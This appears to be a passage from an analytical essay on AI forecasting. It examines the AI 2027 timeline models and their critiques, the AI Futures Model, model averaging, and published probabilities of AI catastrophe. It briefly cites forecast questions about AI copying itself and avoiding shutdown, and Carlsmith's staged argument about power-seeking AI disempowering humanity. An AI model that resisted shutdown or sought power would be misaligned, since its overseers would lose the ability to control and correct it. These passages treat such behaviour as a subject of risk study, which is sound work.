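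Later modellers kept the anchors but added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. One such model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, originally gave a date of 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), newer data on computing power and algorithms moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The growth curve in AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario describes a single path. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the team accepted a less likely story in exchange for concrete detail. The range came from a separate timelines model, which forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, roughly an AI that does the work of an AI company's best programmers 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many copies.

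The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic estimated a month and a half. Each gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The model then adds a speed-up from AI helping with research.

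titotal, who is a computational physicist, went through the code in 2025. The resulting article, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objects mainly to the superexponential curve. If doublings shrink by 10% each time, infinitely many of them fit into ten times the length of the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it started and whatever target the forecaster chose.

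A calculation using the two forecasters' targets shows how this affects a range. It counts a month as 167 working hours and leaves out the further speed-up from AI research.

| Target | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates of how capable the AI had to be differed by a factor of 80. That difference changes the arrival date by 28 months on the steady curve, but by less than eight on the superexponential curve. When one Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

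The original model treated both the 10% and the starting horizon as exact. The 10% should have had a wide distribution because it matters so much. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15%, after 30 months. A chart published with the scenario gave the figure as 15%, and Lifland agreed that the chart did not represent the model's output.

Past data can't show which curve is right. titotal fitted two curves, each with three free parameters, to METR's 11 data points about equally well. One gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. Running the model backwards was more informative, because it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%.

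The forecasters preferred their second method, which starts from the date when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. A curve fitted to past scores gave an 80% interval of early 2026 to early 2027 for that date. The simulation instead used dates that the forecasters entered themselves, which Lifland said the fitted curve had informed. His interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The second method then extrapolates time horizons much as the first does, so it has the same problem with the growth curve.

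### The modellers' reply

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He accepted some of its points and dropped one of the arguments for superexponential growth, but he disagreed with titotal about method. He had already released a version of the model that treated the 10% as uncertain. The modellers argued that theirs was still the least bad timeline model available, and that publishing it let other people find its faults and build on it.

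They also had a theoretical reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. If AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, their horizon becomes infinite, which steady exponential growth can never achieve. The modellers acknowledged in their write-up that METR measures an AI's absolute success rate, not whether it beats a person, so the horizon may stay finite as long as longer tasks are harder. titotal objects that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean succeeding at a task that would take a person forever, and that even a thousand-year horizon would require an extremely powerful AI. Even if the horizon does eventually become infinite, that is little evidence of how fast it will grow over the next three years.

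Mowshowitz argues in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data. He thinks titotal sometimes demands too close a match. That is a fair complaint about small mismatches, but the choice of growth curve matters more, because two curves that fit the data equally well give forecasts that are years apart.

Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's median of December 2028, partly because he thought the model might be wrong in ways he had not identified. The simulation's results did not include that allowance.

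### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new one tracks "effective compute", training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Computing power, human researchers and AI labour contribute to its growth. The first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lose all its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Later stages cover AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and then AI improving itself with no human researchers. The group says only some of the inputs have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses.

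With median inputs, the superexponential version of the old model reached a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model reached it in December 2031. Of this five-year shift, about one year came from revised inputs, mostly for time horizons, one year from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, one year from modelling the computation that experiments need, and two years from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation. The old model had a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up. Its designers had also built in, without noticing, the assumption that further software progress never gets harder to achieve, which no distribution on the inputs could have covered.

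The forecast date still depended on the shape of the growth curve. When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential trend with an exponential one and left his other inputs alone, the date for an Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, brought the date forward to 2030.

People can get very different ranges from the same equations. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project was asked why Kokotajlo's dates were earlier than Lifland's. It first cited their estimates of the present doubling time, which were 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. The table shows the forecasts for an Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, after each forecaster used judgement to adjust the model's output. They all assume development goes as fast as technically feasible.

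| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |

The early ends of the ranges are within five months of each other, but the late ends are 40 years apart. Anyone who treated one of these ranges as "the model's range" would be relying heavily on one person's choice of inputs.

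Kokotajlo was "slightly more confident" in August because three ways of estimating the requirement for an Automated Coder had given him similar dates. They used time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the level for an Automated Coder at 20, and thought the excess over 1 was doubling every five months. Going from an excess of 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the current uplift were 1.04, which he regarded as roughly the lowest possible value, the same calculation would give 44 months.

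The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One person chose the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project admits that existing views may have subconsciously influenced the authors' choices. The methods also differ only in how they set the requirement for an Automated Coder. They share the rest of the model, including the effect of AI on the pace of research, so an error in the shared part can make all three dates wrong.

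More data should narrow a range on average, as the AI Futures Project told a reader. But it can widen the range when the milestone starts to look further away.

### A surprise within three months

In November Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The miss concerned the effect of AI on research, which all three August methods included and the December revision had reduced.

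Whether it was a miss depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and its figure for AI's share of the acceleration, about 80%, is a guess. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of the acceleration as AI does. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its best AI instead of an older model, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computation. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an overall speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12, though the true figure is probably somewhat higher. If Tadepalli is right, the August model may not have missed. Forecasters can measure a time horizon fairly directly, but to estimate how much AI speeds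 up research they need a second model, which has its own structural uncertainty.

Lifland and colleagues then forecast when AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers. They discarded every run of their model that did not match the 1.7 figure, and the median of the remaining runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering runs is a sound way to learn about a model's inputs if its equations are right. But at most 4% of the runs survived, so the equations may be wrong, and the surviving runs may match the data for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusions. Small errors matter because, as Mowshowitz points out, slight differences in acceleration can produce very different dates.

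Tadepalli also questions a later step in the model, from an AI that outperforms all human AI researchers to one that outperforms experts in nearly every field. The model treats this as one more research milestone. People with late timelines often argue that progress in other fields must wait for data that AI companies cannot generate themselves. METR's report contains no evidence about this, so faster AI research should not change the mind of anyone who already expected such a delay.

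### Putting structural uncertainty back

One remedy is model averaging. The forecaster runs several models, gives each a weight, and pools the results as she would pool experts' forecasts.

The month-long task example has four structures. If the (first) doubling time is lognormally distributed with an 80% range of 4 to 7 months, the pooled 80% interval depends on the weights as follows.

| Weights on the four structures | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
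|---|---|---|---|
| All on steady doublings, 167 hours | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 25% each | 22 months | 35 months | 70 months |
| 70% on steady doublings, 167 hours; 10% on each of the others | 23 months | 31 months | 52 months |
| 70% on steady doublings, 16,700 hours; 10% on each of the others | 27 months | 58 months | 83 months |

All three averages give wider ranges than the single model, but their 90th percentiles run from 52 to 83 months, depending on weights the forecaster has to choose. In principle, she could use data to set them, since Bayes' rule updates each model's weight in proportion to how well it predicted the observations. But when two curves fit the past equally well, as titotal's did, the ratio of their weights stays where she first set it. Over the next few years the curves will diverge and new data will show which fits better, but by then the forecast will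 be less useful.

The AI Futures Project has averaged in this way since August, when each author began weighting the three methods for dating an Automated Coder. Uplift got the most weight because its target is clearer. This weighting covers uncertainty about one component of the model. Averaging different forecasters' distributions covers more, since forecasters disagree about structure as well as inputs, though no average includes a structure that nobody has proposed. Ord suggests in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people "could do a lot worse" than to mix the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil.

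A discrepancy term allows for unknown faults in a model. The forecaster treats the true waiting time as the model's answer multiplied by an error factor with its own distribution. Suppose she is 80% confident that the model that gave 23 to 40 months is wrong by no more than a factor of two in either direction. Combining the two sources of error widens the interval to 14 to 64 months.

The factor of two should come from the model's past errors, but timeline models have very short track records. In August the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which suggested its forecasts were too early. In November, on the narrower measure of how much AI speeds up research, it found Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. A correction based on the August finding would have moved that part of the forecast later, when it needed to move earlier.

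The third approach is to reserve some probability for "none of these models". Halstead did something similar in August. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, which is about the same as reserving 11 to 14% for a failure of the model and placing all of it after 2035. Lifland made a larger change in December 2025, moving the model's median about a year and a half later, to mid-2032, and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages.

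Halstead and Lifland both put most of their reserved probability on later dates, which makes sense if unforeseen obstacles usually cause delays. The November surprise, however, was toward earlier dates. A forecaster who doubts her model's structure should therefore consider also adding some probability before the model's 10th percentile, unless she can explain why its errors would only make its dates too early.

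### Why publish a model at all?

The AI Futures Project defends using a model even if the weights, the error factor and the reserved probability are all judgements, because a forecaster who guessed the range directly would make the same judgements in her head, where nobody could examine them. It has also found models useful for identifying which arguments matter most, and its best guess is that quantitative extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone.

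The dispute over *AI 2027* supports the first of these claims. The model's code was public, so readers could inspect the model and change its assumptions, which they can't do with a range that came from intuition. titotal used the code to find the fixed 10%, the unused RE-Bench curve and the implausible speed for 2022. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that accepts much of the critique, mentions that its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the code.

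A formal model can still do harm if its precise output leads people to trust it more than its assumptions justify. The economist Paul Samuelson's projections that Soviet output would overtake American output also rested on explicit assumptions, and the projections were badly wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions challenge the core assumptions of influential AI forecasting models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes, as happens in climate and economic modelling. Until that is routine, modellers could at least publish the interval from each plausible model structure next to the combined interval. In Kokotajlo's case, readers would have seen in December 2025 that the choice of growth curve alone made a difference of five years.

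## Are published probabilities of AI catastrophe overconfident?

A probability of catastrophe is overconfident when it is too close to 0 or 1. Unlike the range of dates a timeline model produces, it is a single number that already includes all of the forecaster's uncertainty, so it cannot be too narrow.

People often call the probability of AI catastrophe p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people learned in September 2026, after a widely read resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, that AI researchers put it at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include lesser disasters.

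### What "5 to 20%" means

Some forecasters give a range of probabilities, such as 5 to 20%. Unlike an 80% interval for a date, this range can't be checked against what happens, because the catastrophe will either occur or not, and neither outcome is a probability that could fall inside the range. Readers need to know what the forecaster meant by the range to interpret it.

A range of probabilities may describe disagreement within a group, as in the surveys about dates, even if each member is confident in a single number. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that the confidence intervals around the medians in the XPT, the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters, do not show individual uncertainty either.

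The opinion behind a range may also change with the wording of the question. Members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's experts and superforecasters, who had thought more about the subject or were more used to probabilities. But a commenter pointed out that an effect much smaller than a factor of a million could still make an enormous difference.

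Other forecasters use a range as shorthand for their estimates under two scenarios, such as 5% if governments regulate AI strictly and 20% if they don't. A forecaster who thinks these scenarios are equally likely does have a single probability, 12.5%.

A forecaster with an imprecise belief goes further and denies that her evidence supports any single number. She might pay up to 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the catastrophe happens, sell one for 20 cents or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. (Nobody could collect on a ticket for extinction, but the prices show what she believes.)

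### The main estimates

In the XPT, "extinction" meant that AI reduced the human population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant that it killed more than 10% of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians.

| AI risk | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
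| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the median probability of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts.

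Individual answers varied far more than the medians. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the XPT forecasts into yearly risks. The middle 90% of the nonzero forecasts of AI extinction range from about one in a million to 37% when converted back into totals for 2023 to 2100. Seven participants, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero, which is overconfident on any view because no evidence could raise a probability of zero.

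The estimates vary so widely that the group's overall figure depends on the averaging method. The ordinary mean of the yearly risks is 0.12%, while the geometric mean, which gives less weight to high answers, is about 0.0055%. If the yearly risk stayed constant until 2100, the total risk would be about 9% using the ordinary mean and 0.4% using the geometric mean.

Defining extinction as a population below 5,000 is also a very strict standard. Scott Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, that even a nuclear war would leave survivors in bunkers and on remote islands. He had previously put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%.

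The 2023 survey of AI conference authors by Grace and colleagues covered many more people. Some respondents assumed that HLMI would eventually exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes. They gave a median of 5% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", as quoted on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. Others estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median was also 5%, but a separate group, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. A catastrophe with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause, so at least one of these medians reflects the wording more than a settled belief. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability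 of at least 10%.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the latest figures from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular expert panel, which date from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe almost exactly as the XPT did. The median expert gave a 2% chance of one by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Even the second figure is below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022, before four years of fast progress. The most likely reason is that different people answered. According to a comment on the XPT announcement, about 42% of the XPT's experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat.

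In LEAP, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050, which was higher than the experts' 62%. The two groups therefore disagree more about whether harm from AI could threaten humanity than about whether AI will do serious harm.

Other alarming headlines use thresholds between these two. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), that study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP's median expert gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe killing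 more than 800 million people by 2030, even with rapid progress. These estimates may be compatible because LEAP's threshold is much higher.

### Eight weeks of argument

Critics suspected that the XPT's four months of discussion had changed few minds because the superforecasters had not heard the best arguments for AI risk, so the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts in April and May 2023. The participants read background material, debated online and held regular one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

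Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The final ranges do not overlap. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap is weak evidence about experts in general. But the gap shrank surprisingly little. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the political reaction to the newly released GPT-4 rather than anything the skeptics had said.

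The participants then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. For a typical pair, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Most of that narrowing would come from the concerned participant becoming slightly less worried if METR found no such abilities.

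Both groups expected AI to surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that a broader set of terrible outcomes, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, would occur within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI will have these effects. The groups also disagreed about whether AI would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and how much to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

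### What the gap proves

Suppose both groups answered 100 questions like this one, and the concerned group's probabilities averaged 20% while the skeptics' averaged 0.12%. About 20 of the events would happen if the concerned group were calibrated, and probably none would if the skeptics were. Calibrated forecasters can disagree about individual events, but their average probabilities over the same large set of events must match the share that happen, so at least one group would be miscalibrated.

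The XPT gives some reason to think such differences persist across questions. Participants who estimated higher risks from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from biological and nuclear disasters. The median expert put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6%, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. However, these are only a few related questions, and none of the long-range ones has resolved.

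The outcome of a single question is not enough to tell which group is at fault. If no existential catastrophe occurs by 2100, the likelihood ratio will favour the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% over the concerned group's 20% by only 1.25 to one.

Indirect evidence counts against both sides. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when feedback was unlikely to embarrass them. The participants who best predicted others' answers also gave lower risk estimates. In the top fifth, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among the few experts. But superforecasters owed their advantage at this task to predicting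 other superforecasters, whom they may just know well.

On the other hand, the superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks by more than the experts had. A probability as low as theirs is also a stronger claim, since someone who says 0.1% is almost certain that the catastrophe won't happen, while someone who says 20% will not be very surprised by either outcome. Near-certainty can be justified when the evidence is good. Experts put the yearly chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion because they have well-tested physics and can observe asteroids. Forecasters of AI risk have to rely on arguments instead, and those may be wrong.

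### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of the disaster if her argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

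Suppose a skeptic's argument implies a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and would put the risk at 5% if it did. Her overall probability should be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. This is almost six times 0.1%, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues point out that the correction also lowers very high estimates. The table keeps the doubt at 10% and varies the other two numbers.

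| Risk if the argument is sound | Total, if the risk is otherwise 5% | Total, if the risk is otherwise 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.59% | 2.1% |
| 3% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 18.5% | 20% |
| 95% | 86% | 87.5% |

Someone who argues that catastrophe is 95% likely should therefore say about 86%, while an estimate of 20% hardly changes.

A 10% doubt is not excessive for an argument about an unprecedented technology. Even in physics, experts missed a flaw in an important safety argument. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began running in New York State, physicists calculated that the chance of the particle accelerator destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. They relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. But nobody would have survived to observe it if they had, so survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The accelerator had run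 for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was lower still, but it depended on further assumptions. The original calculation also had around 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

Some claims are more extreme. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made by the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. A figure that low assumes the argument behind it is correct. It doesn't reflect the physicist's real uncertainty, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is certain to be much larger.

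The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument fails. A flaw in an argument for safety does not make a disaster likely, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use for particle physics. For AI, one option could be the other side's estimate. If the median skeptic, at 0.12%, gave a 10% chance that the concerned group's 20% was right, her estimate would rise to about 2.1%. If a concerned participant gave a 10% chance that the skeptic's figure was right, his estimate would fall from 20% to about 18%. Both change by about two percentage points, but the skeptic's estimate rises 17-fold while the concerned participant's falls by a tenth. To stay below 0.5%, the skeptic must give the concerned view less than a 2% chance of being right.

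She could reply that she has several arguments. Two independent arguments, each with a 10% chance of failure, would both fail only 1% of the time, which would lower the total in the first example from 0.59% to 0.15%. The skeptics doubted that AI would have a reason to kill everyone, and they also expected people to respond to warning signs. But if AI improved very quickly, people would have less time to discover AI's goals and to respond, so both arguments could fail together.

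The same doubt can be counted twice, as with disagreement over dates. A superforecaster who says 0.38% may already have allowed for the chance that the worried experts are right. That is much less plausible for the skeptic whose forecast at the end of the project was one in a million, because even a 1% chance that the concerned group was right would raise it to 0.2%, about 2,000 times higher. The lowest published probabilities are therefore very likely overconfident, but the formula does not show that 0.38% is.

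### Multiplying the stages

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to make the reasoning behind a higher estimate explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six stages and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The table combines the last two stages, using the 37% probability implied by his total of 5%.

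| Stage | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and outperforms the best humans at powerful tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed AI does seek power, causing damage of, say, $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
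| This permanently disempowers humanity, and that is an existential catastrophe | 37% | 5% |

The product is very sensitive to its inputs. Raising all five figures in the table by ten percentage points would increase the result to 12%, and lowering them by ten points would reduce it to 1.7%. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

Overconfidence about the stages can make the final probability too high or too low. Suppose there are four stages and each really has a 70% chance, so the product is 24%. A forecaster who overconfidently gives each one 90% gets 66%. If each stage really has a 30% chance, the product is 0.8%, and a forecaster who gives each one 10% gets 0.01%. Carlsmith's list has some stages above 50% and some below, so the errors would partly cancel. Doubling the odds of the stages above 50% and halving the odds of those below would lower his 5% to about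 3%.

Multiplication also gives the wrong answer if a forecaster judges each stage separately. Suppose she thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of four stages has an 80% chance if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each stage on its own then looks like 50%, and multiplying the four gives 6%. But the product is 41% in the hard case and 0.2% in the easy one, which average to 21%. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities avoid this mistake in principle, but in practice it is difficult to imagine that three alarming things have already happened and then judge the fourth as someone in that world would.

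A list can leave out stages too. Several skeptics in the adversarial collaboration thought that an AI would need capable robots to threaten humanity, and that people would be slow to adopt new technology. Adding a stage with a 50% chance would halve the product if the existing probabilities didn't already account for it. A list can also omit routes to catastrophe, which makes the total too low. Carlsmith considered only power-seeking AI and acknowledged that there are many other ways to worry about AI. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a similar chain with slightly different claims, so people who accept the general argument can still divide it into different steps.

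The largest effect may come from the choice of which outcome to break into stages. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a concerned participant who noticed that skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned list the things that must go right for it to survive. Multiplying five items at 50% each gives a 3% probability of extinction on the first list and a 3% probability of survival on the second. A forecaster can check her estimates by making both lists. If the two answers don't add up to 100%, she has misjudged some of the stages.

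Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about how much weight long arguments deserve. One thought that the group concerned about AI risk had to rely on them because it was predicting a break with all of history. Another replied that this did not justify it, since long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and the concerned group's argument had failed to persuade people chosen for their good forecasting records. That is a fair reason for the concerned group to lower its estimates, but a weaker reason to lower them to near zero, because the skeptics' confidence that society will respond in time is also a prediction about an unprecedented situation.

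### Should anyone use these numbers?

One response to published probabilities of AI catastrophe is to ignore them. Axios says there is no scientific way to work out the odds of AI killing off humanity, and there is no record of similar events from which to calculate a frequency. Sarma and colleagues take a more moderate view of AI forecasts in general. They want governments to use forecasts to identify scenarios worth preparing for, not to plan around one precise figure. Defence planners, for instance, prepare for a war without first agreeing on its probability. A government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening also still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance.

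*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the stronger objection with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA dismissed warnings about the launch from its contractor's engineers. Like people estimating AI risk, those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever people must choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. A government that refuses to put a number on AI risk will still either regulate AI or leave it alone, and either decision makes sense only given some view of how large the risk is.

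This reply justifies using rough numbers, but not treating them as measurements. LEAP's separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress are more useful than a single p(doom), because they show how much the estimate depends on the pace of progress, which people can observe by 2030 and partly control. People who disagree about the numbers may also still agree on some conclusions. The XPT's experts gave a probability of human extinction from AI eight times as high as the superforecasters did, but both groups gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 among the risks to humanity.

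## Should forecasters deliberately widen their ranges, and by how much?

One reason to widen the stated ranges in AI forecasts before using them is that people's ranges on other subjects have usually been too narrow. Weather forecasters overcame this because they found out every day whether they were right, but nobody gets that kind of feedback about AGI. Informed people also disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, so many of them must be wrong.

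Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, makes the fullest case for wider ranges. Ord thinks there isn't enough evidence to pin down when transformative AI will arrive, and that forecasters should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His two reasons are that a forecaster's peers will often see things more clearly than she does, and that many experts, including those known for expecting AGI soon, give very wide ranges themselves. For example, someone who expects AGI within a year of 2030 because Daniel Kokotajlo's median is 2030 is far more confident than Kokotajlo is.

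Ord thinks the best short answer to when AGI will arrive is "We don't know". In the July interview with Wiblin, he explained why it is so hard to date AGI from the evidence. AI keeps going from weak to near-perfect performance on benchmarks, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Even if METR's trend in time horizons continued exactly, nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AGI.

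Ord's second reason also limits his conclusion, because if the leading forecasters already publish broad ranges, they may not need to widen them. His advice applies most clearly to people who repeat a forecaster's median without the range, which Ord lists among the common mistakes about timelines.

### Multiplying the width

The most direct way to widen a range is to multiply its width by a correction factor. Suppose a forecaster's 90% ranges have contained the truth only 50% of the time. If her errors follow a bell curve, a range has to extend 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the centre to contain the truth 90% of the time, but only 0.674 to contain it 50% of the time. She should therefore multiply the width of her ranges by 1.645 ÷ 0.674, or about 2.4.

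For AGI, it makes more sense to widen a range on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a forecaster's median is 6 years from now and her 90% range is 3 to 12 years. If she stretched both sides of the range by a factor of 2.44 on an ordinary scale, it would begin more than a year ago. On a logarithmic scale, the original range runs from half the median to twice the median. Stretching it by 2.44 turns this factor of 2 into 2 to the power of 2.44, or about 5.4, so the new range is 1.1 to 33 years.

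If waiting times follow a lognormal curve, her probabilities change as follows.

| AGI arrives | Before widening | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 0.5% | 14% |
| Within 4 years | 17% | 35% |
| Within 6 years | 50% | 50% |
| Within 10 years | 89% | 69% |
| After more than 20 years | 0.2% | 12% |

Widening her range makes her probability of arrival within two years about 30 times higher, and her probability of a wait of more than 20 years almost 60 times higher. Her median stays at 6 years, but her average wait rises from 6.6 to 10.2 years because the late end of the range moves much further than the early end.

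The factor of 2.4 is also correct only if the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve. If large errors are more common than that, widening by 2.4 will not bring the hit rate up to 90%. With Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed curve, the same forecaster would need to multiply her width by 3.1.

### Mixing in ignorance

A forecaster can also average her distribution with one that uses very little knowledge of AI. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) provides such a forecast for AGI, which it defines as software that matches people at almost all cognitive work without costing more than they do.

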